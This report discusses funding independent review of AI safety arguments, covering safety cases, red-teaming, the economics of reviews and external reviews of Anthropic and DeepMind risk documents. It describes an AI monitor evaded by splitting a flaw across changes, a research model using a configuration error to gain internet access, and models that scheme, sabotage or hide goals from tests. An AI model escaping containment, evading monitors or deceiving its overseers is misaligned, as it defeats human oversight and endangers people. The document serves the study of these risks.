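# Funding independent scrutiny of AI safety arguments

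## What an AI safety argument is and who checks it today

An AI safety argument is a reasoned claim, backed by evidence, that the risks of an AI system are acceptably low. The company that builds the system, called the developer, usually writes the argument before deciding whether to keep training the system, let employees use it or release it to the public. Scrutiny is independent work that tests whether the argument holds. Customers, governments and the public all have a stake in the result, but checking requires rare skills, time, funding and often access to confidential material.

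Suppose a developer wants its engineers to use a new model to write the company's software. The top-level claim of its safety argument is that the model will not slip a harmful flaw into that software unnoticed. Three sub-claims support it: a second AI system, the monitor, reads every change the model makes; the monitor catches at least 95 percent of harmful flaws; and an engineer inspects whatever the monitor flags before the change takes effect. The evidence for the 95 percent figure is a test in which staff planted 200 flaws and the monitor caught 192. The argument also depends on assumptions, which developers do not always write down: the planted flaws must resemble the ones the model would write, and the model must behave the same way when it can tell that someone is testing it.

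A safety case sets out in full the argument that a particular system is safe for a particular use. It links the top-level claim to sub-claims, and each sub-claim to its evidence. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) divide a safety case into four parts: objectives (what "safe enough" means), arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope in which these apply. The system counts as unsafe until the argument is convincing. A list of good practices the developer followed does not qualify, because a safety case has to end in a claim about outcomes.

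Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a widely released AI model. The objective is to keep the probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the system could not do such harm even if it tried, and the evidence includes capability tests and a report from outside red-teamers, people who deliberately try to make the system fail. The scope includes a margin for a year of expected improvement in prompting and in the software around the model, plus some further training. Once the system exceeds that margin, the developer has to write a new case. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch as an illustration and do not vouch for its soundness.

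A risk report is a looser document in which a developer explains how large it thinks a given risk is and why. It may contain a full safety case or only parts of one. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote a pilot risk report on sabotage, the danger that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would covertly work against the people in charge of them.

### From oil and rail to AI

Safety cases developed in energy, petrochemicals and transport. Companies in those industries had previously assured safety by following design rules for their products. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules gave companies little reason to examine the safety of a system as a whole. Safety cases made companies responsible for doing so, and later spread to defense, aerospace, software and self-driving cars.

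Safety cases have spread, but Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence on how well they work. Their effectiveness is hard to study because the accidents they are meant to prevent are rare. Most practitioners consider them effective. Critics answer that an adequate safety case is very hard to write and just as hard to review, so the document can give false assurance. If the critics are even partly right, the value of a safety case depends largely on how hard someone has tried to find flaws in it.

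Safety cases are a plausible fit for AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems), concludes that frontier AI is safety-critical in some uses, by a standard definition that covers systems whose failure could kill people or do significant property damage. Developers came to safety cases through safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies for managing risk. By October 2024, sixteen companies had committed to publishing a framework and four had done so: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic. A framework typically names dangerous capabilities and the thresholds at which extra safeguards apply, while a safety case must also justify those thresholds.

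OpenAI began to work towards safety cases in the autumn of 2026, after two containment failures. In July an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. During the pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) continues. OpenAI still described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and conceded that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power would be hard. On November 18 it described its safeguards from training to deployment in *Managing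 frontier AI risk*. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves from research to staff use, and again before release, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. OpenAI has also delayed some models, GPT-6.1 Astra among them, because they were not yet up to its safety standards.

The first readers of a safety case at OpenAI would be the company's own managers. According to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news item, the September guidelines give a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist each a veto over the training run. Under the company's older deployment rules, in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. Everyone in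 both processes works for OpenAI or sits on its board. Outsiders do test the most capable models and their protections against misuse, but this is different from reviewing the safety argument.

### Three kinds of scrutiny

Someone who reviews the written argument checks whether the conclusion follows from the claims, evidence and assumptions. In the coding example, a careful reader would notice that a monitor that catches 192 of 200 flaws misses 4 percent. If the model attempts 50 harmful flaws, and each independently has a 4 percent chance of getting through, there is about an 87 percent chance that at least one will. So the argument needs another sub-claim, that the model seldom attempts harm. The developer has not made that sub-claim, and attacking the monitor would not have revealed the omission.

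Outsiders have done this kind of review a few times. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how third parties saw early drafts of the risk assessment for gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, and sent back critiques and recommendations. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report. A reviewer who sees the confidential version can also tell the public whether the redactions are reasonable, which readers of the public version cannot judge. But a reviewer who only reads documents mostly has to take the reported test results on trust.

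Red-teaming tests the system itself. In the example, a red team might discover that the monitor always misses a flaw split across three harmless-looking changes. The document doesn't mention this because the developer does not know it. Academic researchers similarly showed that people can break a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and spread them over several accounts, and the same method was later used in actual misuse. Brundage and colleagues draw on penetration testing, in which a company hires experts to attack its own network, and note that such testers find critical security holes that well-qualified in-house teams have missed.

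A successful red-team attack shows that a defense is weak against attackers of that skill, but a failed attack shows much less, because a better-equipped attacker might still get in. The system may also be capable of worse behavior than anything the testers saw. Evaluators have often received a model only in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests at that point could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company around the model, such as whether its monitors cover every use and what staff do when an alarm goes off, and evaluators can't determine these things by prompting a finished model.

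Anyone can publicly critique a developer's safety argument, without an invitation, by comparing its published claims with its earlier promises, its conduct and other evidence. In the invented case, a critic might point out that the company once promised that two people would read every change an AI makes, and that the new argument leaves this promise out. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger, made a similar comparison in November in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements that OpenAI then signed but concluded that they fell short of the pledge. Groups such as SaferAI and the AI Safety Index grade developers' safety frameworks side by side.

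Public critics can also criticize the reviewers, which a hired reviewer is badly placed to do. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Whether or not that is fair to METR, the objection concerns the checking arrangement, and a reviewer would not have found it by reading Anthropic's documents carefully or by attacking Claude. Public critique is limited because critics work from what developers choose to disclose, which can be misleading.

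### Who does the work, and how many they are

Most of the specialists work at small nonprofits such as METR and Apollo Research. Apollo concentrates on deception by models, SecureBio assesses biological risks, and Transluce studies models' internal workings. Firms such as Gray Swan and Haize Labs test how well safeguards withstand attack. Academics also contribute a great deal of testing and criticism, mostly with the same access as any other user. Brundage and colleagues regard them as the obvious source of more reviewers.

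Governments run their own institutes. The UK's AI Security Institute is the largest by published figures and is comparatively open about its methods. Its American counterpart, a division of the Commerce Department, was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office as well, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). Both institutes have tested models before release and found problems that developers then fixed.

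Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that dedicated safety evaluation of frontier AI employed "only a few hundred" people full time. They estimated that METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff, Apollo Research 15 to 20, and the UK institute over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. Those three organizations account for around 140 to 170 people, a large share of the field. The figures are approximate and leave out conventional security auditors, who are far more numerous but seldom look at risks specific to AI.

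The AI Evaluator Forum, an association through which evaluators agree on common standards, started with eight members in December 2025 and had twelve by late November 2026, according to *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026). More members does not necessarily mean more staff, and the work has grown too. Anthropic has promised to take in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, and named METR as an example. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Two of the largest developers are drawing on some of the same small organizations, so the number of agreements may grow faster than the amount of checking.

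These sums are tiny compared with the cost of building AI. Altman said in 2023 that training GPT-4, now an old model, had cost more than $100 million, which exceeds the UK institute's entire annual budget. Brundage and colleagues report that outside assessors generally have a fraction of the computing budget, staff and tools of the companies they assess. Assessments often last only days and rarely more than a few weeks, while certification in aviation or nuclear power takes months. A few hundred people could read many safety cases in a year, but it is much more doubtful that they could attack the systems behind them as hard as a capable adversary would.

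### Who pays now, and four ways to buy more

Philanthropy and payments from developers fund most independent evaluators, and taxpayers fund the government institutes. People distrust each source of money for different reasons. Bak-Coleman objects to evaluators' ties to industry and to charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct giving to where it does the most good. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their links to the movement.

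A funder or regulator who wants more scrutiny than this can choose among four designs. A bounty is a payment promised in advance for each confirmed flaw that fits published rules. A prize is a payment for the contest entries that judges rank highest. In subsidized adversarial review, an outside funder pays a reviewer to look for flaws, and the fee is the same whatever the verdict. An audit mandate is a rule or binding agreement that requires a developer to undergo independent checking.

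## Working out which checks nobody will pay for

A funder adds nothing by paying for a check that a developer or its customers would have bought anyway. Before choosing among bounties, prizes, adversarial review and mandates, the funder needs to know which checks will not happen without outside money, and why. Economists have already worked out most of the relevant theory for goods such as street lighting and basic research.

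### A finding that everyone can use

A published review is a public good, meaning that one person can use it without leaving less for others and that it is hard to withhold from people who have not paid. If a reviewer shows that a developer's monitor misses a certain kind of flaw, customers, regulators and rival companies can all act on the finding, whether or not they paid for it. Each has a reason to let somebody else pay, which economists call free-riding. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues make the same point about AI safety as a whole in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. A company bears the cost of its own safety measures but cannot capture all the benefits, so markets may supply too little safety.

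The reviewer could instead sell the finding to a few subscribers and keep it from everyone else. That brings in money but wastes most of the finding's value, because telling the other customers would cost almost nothing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly warns that companies following private incentives will keep their libraries of rare AI failures to themselves as a commercial advantage, even though other testers could use them.

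In the 1950s the economist Paul Samuelson gave the standard test for how much of a public good to provide. A sandwich is worth making if one person values it at more than it costs. Everyone shares the same published review, so the right comparison is between its cost and the sum of what it is worth to each of them:

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≥ C

Here b₁ is the benefit to the first party, n is the number of parties and C is the cost. The test applies to each addition as well as to the whole. For example, a third month of reviewing should go ahead only if the total extra benefit to all parties covers the cost of that month. Where a government pays, some economists would require the benefits to exceed the cost by some margin, because raising taxes also has costs.

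A private buyer compares the full cost with its own benefit alone, rather than applying Samuelson's test. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, explained why the shortfall is likely to be especially bad when the product is knowledge. Nobody can predict what research will find, and investors who cannot pass on that risk tend to avoid it. The producer captures only part of what the knowledge is worth, because using it tends to reveal it and any buyer can pass it along. Knowledge also costs the same to produce however many firms use it, so the efficient price for one more user is close to zero, which is too little to pay for the research.

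Arrow also noticed that information is hard to sell, because the buyer cannot judge its worth before seeing it and has no need to pay afterward. Suppose a reviewer finds a way past a developer's monitor and offers to sell the finding to a bank for $200,000. The bank asks what it is. Once the reviewer explains that the monitor misses any flaw split across three changes, the bank has what it needs. Arrow thought buyers might instead rely on the average past value of similar information, but a reviewer with an unusually serious finding would then get the price of an ordinary one. A report that finds no flaws is even harder to sell, because a buyer who has read it may still be unable to tell whether the search was careful.

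On Arrow's account, underinvestment should be worst for basic research, whose results are useful only as an input to other research. The counterpart here is research on how to check safety arguments, such as finding a reliable way to tell whether a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Every reviewer would use such a method, but the customers of any one developer have little reason to finance it.

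Arrow concluded that governments or other bodies outside the profit system would have to pay for much research. He thought the best way anyone could hope to decide how much to spend was to estimate future returns from past ones. Reviews of AI safety arguments have almost no record of past returns, so a funder has to build the estimate from its parts.

### What a review is worth

A review that looks for flaws pays off when four things come together: the argument has a serious flaw, the reviewer finds it, somebody makes a different decision as a result, and the new decision prevents a loss. The expected value is

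P(flaw) × P(found if present) × P(decision changes) × loss avoided

where P stands for probability, and each probability assumes that the steps before it have happened.

Suppose, with invented numbers throughout, that the developer whose monitor caught 192 of 200 planted flaws sells the resulting software to 29 businesses. A reviewer offers to test, for $1 million, the assumption that the planted flaws resemble the ones the model would write. There is a 20 percent chance that the argument has a serious flaw, a 50 percent chance that the reviewer would find such a flaw, and a 30 percent chance that the developer would then change its plans and avoid a $100 million loss. The review is therefore worth 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 × $100 million, or $3 million.

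The review passes Samuelson's test because its total benefit is three times its cost. But if the loss would fall equally on the developer and its 29 customers, each of the 30 parties gains only $100,000 from the review, and none of them will spend $1 million on it alone. Eleven parties could split the cost and all come out ahead, but each would rather be one of the nineteen who pay nothing, so the review won't happen unless someone organizes them.

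Assuming equal shares sometimes makes the problem look worse than it is. If more than a third of the loss would fall on the developer, its own share of the benefit would exceed $1 million, and it should buy the review without any help. Blomquist and colleagues use the term "privileged group" for actors with enough at stake to provide a public good whatever others do. They are writing about powerful states, but the same reasoning applies to a company. Both the largest single share and the total therefore matter to a funder.

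People most easily forget the chance that a review changes a decision. If the developer has already announced the release date, the chance that it would alter its plans might be 3 percent instead of 30. The value of the review then drops to $300,000, and nobody, including a philanthropist, should buy it for $1 million. The money would do more good if spent on getting the developer to respond.

The formula leaves out some harms and benefits of review. A reviewer who reports a nonexistent flaw may delay a useful product. A clean review may persuade an overcautious customer to adopt a safe product. Expecting a review might also lead developers to write better arguments, which would be a large benefit if it happened.

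*Reducing misinformation on social media* (Rentschler and Samad, 2026) gives a reason not to assume that scrutiny has a deterrent effect on developers. In its laboratory experiment, 201 university students played a game in which a sender paid for the accuracy of a message and a receiver, who could see the level of accuracy, decided whether to endorse it. In one version, an outside check examined a quarter of messages and deleted the false ones, and the sender then had to pay for a new message. Senders chose an average accuracy of 74.3 percent without the check and 75.4 percent with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The theory had predicted less effort under checking, because receivers can trust a message more once it has survived a possible check. The experiment is only weak evidence about developers, because the receiver never learned of the deleted messages, whereas a developer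 whose argument is refuted in public loses face. Even so, a funder who wants to count a deterrent effect should have some evidence for it.

### When any one party could afford it

Suppose the price of the review falls to $50,000. Each of the 30 parties gains $100,000 from it, so any of them would buy it if sure that nobody else would, but each would prefer that somebody else pay. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, analyzed this situation as a game in which one volunteer is enough to supply the good to everyone, and everyone loses if nobody volunteers.

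Write b for each party's benefit and c for the cost, and suppose that each party buys with probability p, without knowing what the others will do. A party that buys ends up with b − c for certain. A party that waits gets b if at least one of the other n − 1 parties buys, and otherwise gets nothing. If buying were the better choice, everyone would buy, and then it would pay to wait. If waiting were better, nobody would buy, and then it would pay to buy. When all parties follow the same rule, the only stable point is where the two are equally good:

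b − c = b × [1 − (1 − p)^(n−1)]

Rearranging gives (1 − p)^(n−1) = c/b. The chance that all n parties hold back is (1 − p)^n, which is therefore (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). With c/b at one half, the results are:

| Parties | Chance that a given party buys | Chance that nobody buys |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 10 | 7% | 46% |
| 30 | 2% | 49% |

Adding parties makes the review more valuable in total but slightly less likely to happen. If exactly one of the 30 parties bought the review, the group would gain $2.95 million after costs. In the equilibrium, each party expects to gain $50,000, the same as it would get by buying the review itself, so the group expects to gain $1.5 million, about half as much.

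The game also has equilibria in which one particular party always buys the review and the others rely on it. Parties that can talk to each other may settle on such an arrangement, but thirty customers who have never met probably won't. A funder can sometimes solve this problem without paying for the review, by getting the parties to agree on who will buy it.

In laboratory experiments, large groups find a volunteer more often than the theory predicts. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as expected, but that groups with no volunteer became rarer as size increased. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, had subjects play the game once for a benefit of 10 euros. When volunteering cost 5 euros, the same ratio as in the invented example, 67 percent of groups of three had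 a volunteer, very close to the 65 percent that the formula gives. Raising the cost to 8 euros cut this to 41 percent. Yet every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer at either cost, because about a fifth of the people in large groups volunteered, when the theory predicted that hardly any would. That result comes from only a dozen groups of 15 and four larger ones.

The nature of the work may matter more than the size of the group. Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025), in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, hired more than 2,000 online workers to rate comments for hate speech. They then asked who would do another batch, which would earn everyone on the team a bonus. Between 51 and 55 percent agreed, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members. Team size did make a difference in a further experiment, in which workers learned that the extra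 batch had no importance beyond the bonus. Most people who review AI safety arguments presumably think the work matters, so they are closer to the workers in the main experiment.

Some people like to be the one who helps. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, estimated how many of their subjects preferred to do a good deed themselves even if someone else would do it. When helping cost $1, the share was 22 percent if the helper was anonymous and 36 percent if the experimenters announced the helper's name. When it cost $4, the shares fell to 15 and 19 percent.

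These results help explain why people publicly criticize safety arguments for free. A researcher who spends a weekend comparing a developer's report with its earlier promises gives up little, gets public recognition and believes in the cause, so a funder probably doesn't need to pay much for that kind of check. But volunteers in these experiments also gave up little, such as a few dollars or the time to rate another batch of comments, and one volunteer was always enough. The $1 million review costs ten times what any party would gain, and it has an even chance of missing the flaw.

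The chance of missing something creates a separate problem when there are several reviewers. Levkun (2022), in *Communication with Strategic Fact-Checking*, models a sender who makes a claim, an audience that accepts or rejects it, and fact-checkers who can verify the claim at a cost but sometimes fail. A single checker always checks if the cost is below a certain threshold and never checks if it is above. Two checkers who decide at the same time may each hope that the other will do the work.

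Suppose a check fails a quarter of the time and each checker, working alone, would pay up to $100,000 for one. If a check costs $70,000, a lone checker always checks and succeeds 75 percent of the time. With two checkers, Levkun's model has an equilibrium in which each begins a check only 40 percent of the time. At least one then succeeds 51 percent of the time, so the audience would be better off with one checker. If a check costs $20,000, neither checker has a reason to wait, so both always check and the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 94 percent.

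At the higher cost, the checkers may do too little, but there are also equilibria in which one does all the checking and the other does none. Levkun points to evidence that the *Washington Post*'s fact-checkers and PolitiFact overlapped on only about one statement in ten, which would fit such a division of labor. The shortfall also depends on the checkers deciding simultaneously, as they might under deadline pressure. AI reviewers often face that pressure, because developers may give outsiders little time before a release. A funder who pays two organizations to examine the same argument should therefore find out whether each is relying on the other to do it.

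### Why reviewers hold back

Even when someone will pay for a check, there may be nobody willing to do it. In the invented example, the argument has a 20 percent chance of containing a serious flaw, and a reviewer has a 50 percent chance of finding it if it exists, so only one review in ten finds a flaw. A review that finds nothing is still useful because it lowers the chance of a serious flaw from 20 percent to about 11 percent, but few people build a reputation by reporting that they looked hard and found no problem.

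Under what economists call the priority rule, scientific credit goes to the person who first makes a finding public. Dasgupta and David (1987) discuss this rule in *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology*. It eases part of Arrow's problem, because scientists have to disclose a finding to claim it. But it rewards reviewers unevenly. The first person to break a famous model's safeguards gets attention, the second to report the same weakness gets very little, and someone who confirms that a safeguard works may have nothing a journal wants to publish. Even successful criticism may earn less credit than original work. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes weak incentives to break published AI results, in a field where independent replications are uncommon, and recommends rewarding audits and independent verification at least as highly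 as original discovery.

Reviewers also take a risk when they criticize a developer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that outsiders need access to the model and permission to test it, and a developer that dislikes their findings can withhold both next time. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates called for a safe harbor, a promise of legal protection for independent evaluation done in good faith. Brundage and colleagues add that an auditor could be sued over a critical report, which could cost it much more than its fee. An auditor may therefore sensibly turn down the riskiest systems, which most need an independent check.

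Confidentiality lowers the reward further. A reviewer who signs a nondisclosure agreement may do excellent work that future clients can't inspect and colleagues can't build on. The next reviewer spends money rediscovering the same weakness. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because developers have legitimate secrets and publishing a working attack can help criminals.

Finally, qualified reviewers are scarce. If ten qualified teams have full schedules, a funder who commissions an eleventh review mainly takes a team away from another review, perhaps at a higher fee. Training academics to join them, as Brundage and colleagues propose, takes longer than commissioning a review, so a funder who wants more reviews next year may have to pay for training this year.

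### What private buyers would pay for

Some expensive scrutiny of AI happens despite free-riding, because several kinds of private buyer have their own reasons to pay for it. The case for outside funding therefore depends on which checks those buyers leave undone.

Developers are the most important of these buyers. A credible review can help them reassure cautious customers, win government contracts and catch a problem before it becomes a costly incident. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), outside evaluation typically happens when a frontier company opts in or commissions and pays for the work. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to embed independent evaluators, and Anthropic then joined with Accenture, a consulting company, to set up a full evaluation practice.

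A developer pays for reassurance, though, which affects the checks it buys. In Levkun's model, a checker that wants the sender to succeed gains from checking only if the audience would otherwise reject the claim. If the audience would accept it anyway, a check can only hurt. The September promises fit this pattern, since Kalkar and colleagues attribute them to mounting public and political pressure. A developer has much less reason to invite an examiner when customers already want its model, and even less when it uses the model only internally. Brundage and colleagues note that some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence Inc., do not prioritize outside sales, so customers have little influence over them.

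Competition between developers would reward better safety arguments only after somebody had paid to find out which arguments were better. In Rentschler and Samad's experiment, average accuracy rose from 74.3 to 81.1 percent when two senders competed for one receiver's endorsement, but the receivers saw the accuracy of each message as a number on a screen. Someone choosing between two AI models has no such number for the quality of the safety arguments behind them.

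Business customers will pay to learn whether a product works for them. A bank has good reason to test whether a customer-service system leaks account details, because the bank would bear much of the damage. It has little reason to test whether the same model could help someone make a biological weapon. Kalkar and colleagues point out that companies that adopt AI also need to evaluate it in the setting where they use it, but rarely have the information this requires from the developer. One shared audit could save many customers from repeating the same work, but each would rather someone else paid for it.

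Insurers want information about the risks they cover, partly because insurance can make the insured careless, as Arrow observed. A fire policy, for example, weakens the motive to prevent fires. An insurer might therefore require a review before selling a policy, but it has no financial reason to look for ways to reduce losses above the policy limit. If it has sold $50 million of cover, it saves nothing when a review keeps a $50 million accident from becoming a $5 billion one. Some insurers now exclude harms caused by AI altogether, so they have no reason to study those harms.

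A rival developer has the skills to find flaws and a motive to publicize them. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's systems by agreement. Levkun's model suggests that a hostile checker would complement a friendly one, because it pays for a check only when the audience would otherwise accept the claim. The audience can do better with a partisan checker than with one that shares its interests, if the partisan cares enough to pay for a check that the other would not. But rivals normally lack access to confidential evidence, and they share many methods. If every developer assumes that planted flaws resemble real ones, a company that discredits this assumption in a competitor's safety argument also discredits its own argument. Rivals are therefore likely to look for mistakes specific to one company and ignore those the whole industry makes.

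Short sellers could fund research without a customer having to judge the finding in advance, which no other buyer can do. A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back at a lower price. Someone who discovers a flaw can bet against the company before publishing, and the fall in the share price pays for the research. Arrow mentions going short only as a way of shifting risk, but it also avoids the difficulty of selling information.

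The economics limit how often short sellers would pay for such reviews. Suppose a short seller spends $1 million on a review with a one-in-ten chance of finding a flaw, and that publishing the flaw would cut the share price by 5 percent. The short seller would have to bet $200 million to break even on average, before trading costs. The flaw also has to matter to shareholders. Shares in Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, already trade, but Alphabet has so many other businesses that a flaw in one model's safety argument might barely move the price. A listed company that earned nearly all its money from AI models would be a better target. Even then, harm to outsiders would affect the share price only to the extent that investors expected it to lead to lawsuits, regulation or lost customers. A short seller who found no flaw would have no reason to publish the result, so investors would hear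 only about the reviews that found one.

Together these buyers would probably pay for many checks of reliability, security and privacy in products that people already use, and for some searches for embarrassing mistakes. They have little reason to pay for checks on rare disasters that would mostly harm outsiders, on models that a developer uses only internally, or on assumptions that all developers share. They also wouldn't pay much for new methods of checking or for published reviews that find nothing wrong. Brundage and colleagues also doubt that markets alone will be enough. Several of them, like Kalkar and colleagues, work for organizations that would benefit from more demand for evaluation, but the argument that there is a funding gap relies on the buyers' incentives, not on these researchers' opinions.

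### Questions that show a funder what is missing

1. If a reviewer found a serious flaw, would anyone act on it? If not, the failure is in the response, and more reviews will achieve little until that changes.
2. Do the benefits to everyone, added together, exceed the cost? If not, nothing has failed, and the check is not worth buying.
3. Does any single party gain more than the whole cost? If none does, free-riding is the problem, and the check needs outside money or a shared fund.
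4. If several parties gain more than the cost, is each waiting for the others? Then the failure is one of coordination, and agreeing on who will buy the check may be enough.
5. Would the party that now pays suffer from the harm in question? If not, it may be buying a different check from the one the public needs.
6. Could a qualified reviewer start next month with the necessary access? If not, the shortage is of access or people, and a larger budget may only raise fees.
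7. Will the reviewer receive payment and credit after finding nothing? If not, reviewers will tend to chase dramatic flaws and leave duller but important claims unchecked.

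## Specifying what the reviewer must do

Once a funder knows which check is missing, it has to describe that check precisely enough for a reviewer to carry it out. "Review the safety case and report any concerns" is too vague, because a reviewer could do that by correcting the statistics, and the funder would still not know whether the developer should release the model.

If the funder doesn't choose the question a reviewer must answer, the developer probably will. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, METR (2025) reviewed the company's tests of whether a malicious user could retrain the model to reach dangerous levels of capability. OpenAI wanted only recommendations for better tests that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it adopted nine. OpenAI also asked whether it had clearly justified its thresholds for dangerous capability, but not whether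 the thresholds were valid or whether releasing the model was a good idea. A funder who had simply wanted "an outside review of gpt-oss before release" would have got one, but it would not have said whether to release the model, which is the question most people would care about.

Take the invented developer whose monitor caught 192 of 200 planted flaws, and which wants to sell the resulting software to 29 businesses. A better brief for that review might be:

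> Decide whether the evidence available on March 1 justifies selling this software for the next six months. List every assumption the argument needs and try to refute the ones that matter most. Estimate the chance that a harmful flaw reaches a customer, and give a range. Tell us separately whether the developer's argument supports its conclusion and whether you believe the conclusion. List the evidence you asked for and did not get.

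Three reviews from 2026 give some idea of what a funder can expect in return. Two are by METR and concern Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, March 2026) covers the danger of sabotage by the model, and *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (METR, May 2026) covers the danger that it would take over scientific research, especially on AI. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) examines a safety case that Google DeepMind published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro.

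### The claim and the decision

DeepMind claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Barrett and colleagues had trouble establishing what this claim covered. In its safety case, DeepMind had not defined severe harm or explained whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory. The case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

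The reviewers also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it as exploratory research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision. If it was only research, DeepMind may never have meant to include several of the things they found missing, such as a hazard analysis. A funder can prevent this confusion by asking the developer, before hiring reviewers, which decision the argument supports.

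The reviewers had no definition of severe harm, so they wrote their own: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. That was reasonable, but it meant the claim they tested was not exactly the one DeepMind had made.

### Restating the argument and listing its assumptions

The reviewer next writes out the argument in its shortest form, so that everyone can see which steps the conclusion depends on. DeepMind's has two premises:

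1. To cause severe harm by scheming, the model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning an understanding of its own circumstances.
2. The model lacks at least one of these.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so the reviewer should spend most of their time on the premises. Barrett's team gave two people one branch of the argument each, and they then criticized each other's work.

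Anthropic's sabotage argument was longer. It described eight ways in which sabotage could lead to a catastrophe, such as weakening safety research or poisoning the training data of later models. It also made four general claims: (1) the company's training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals; (2) its tests had found no evidence of such goals; (3) the model was very unlikely to be able to hide them from the tests; and (4) the model's limited abilities would make ambitious harm very difficult under existing safeguards. METR agreed with the second and fourth claims, mostly agreed with the first and was uncertain about the third. Its uncertainty about the third also makes the second less reassuring, because the tests could have missed dangerous goals that the model was able to hide.

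Some assumptions are missing from the document. One of the eight dangers was that Claude would sabotage research at other AI companies. The argument against this danger is much weaker if a major competitor uses Claude at scale with poorer safeguards. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report listed the assumption that no major competitor does so, but the new report does not. Comparing a safety argument with the developer's previous one is an easy way to find such omissions, and a funder should always ask for this comparison.

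Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning because it assumed that a model would automate AI research before other dangerous research. It stated this assumption without defending it. In the May review, METR thought the assumption was probably correct but wanted an argument for it.

### Looking for defeaters

A defeater is a reason why a step in an argument could fail. Some contradict the claim itself, such as a flaw that the monitor always misses. Others break the link between the claim and its evidence, such as a sign that the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. The reviewer records each defeater beside the step it threatens. The developer then has to answer it or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

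Barrett and colleagues used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and examining safety cases that Robin Bloomfield, one of the reviewers, devised with John Rushby. Its goal is "indefeasible confidence", meaning that no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion. The reviewers map the claims, arguments and evidence, check that each step follows, and search for defeaters. They may also build counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the original case does not justify deployment. Because Bloomfield helped to devise the method, the team's good opinion of it is not independent evidence that it works. Few arguments about current AI systems are likely to reach indefeasible confidence, so a funder will learn more from the list of defeaters than from a failing verdict.

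The team's most concrete defeater concerned the need for stealth. DeepMind had reasoned that people working under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers cited two accidents as counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code and lost more than $460 million after 45 minutes of unintended orders. In both cases, a single bad change got past the ordinary controls without anyone being stealthy.

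The CrowdStrike example is good, but Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. DeepMind had elsewhere described severe harm as incidents that "significantly harm humanity", so it could reply that neither accident qualifies. How much the counterexamples weaken the safety case therefore depends on the definition of severe harm, which the two sides never agreed on.

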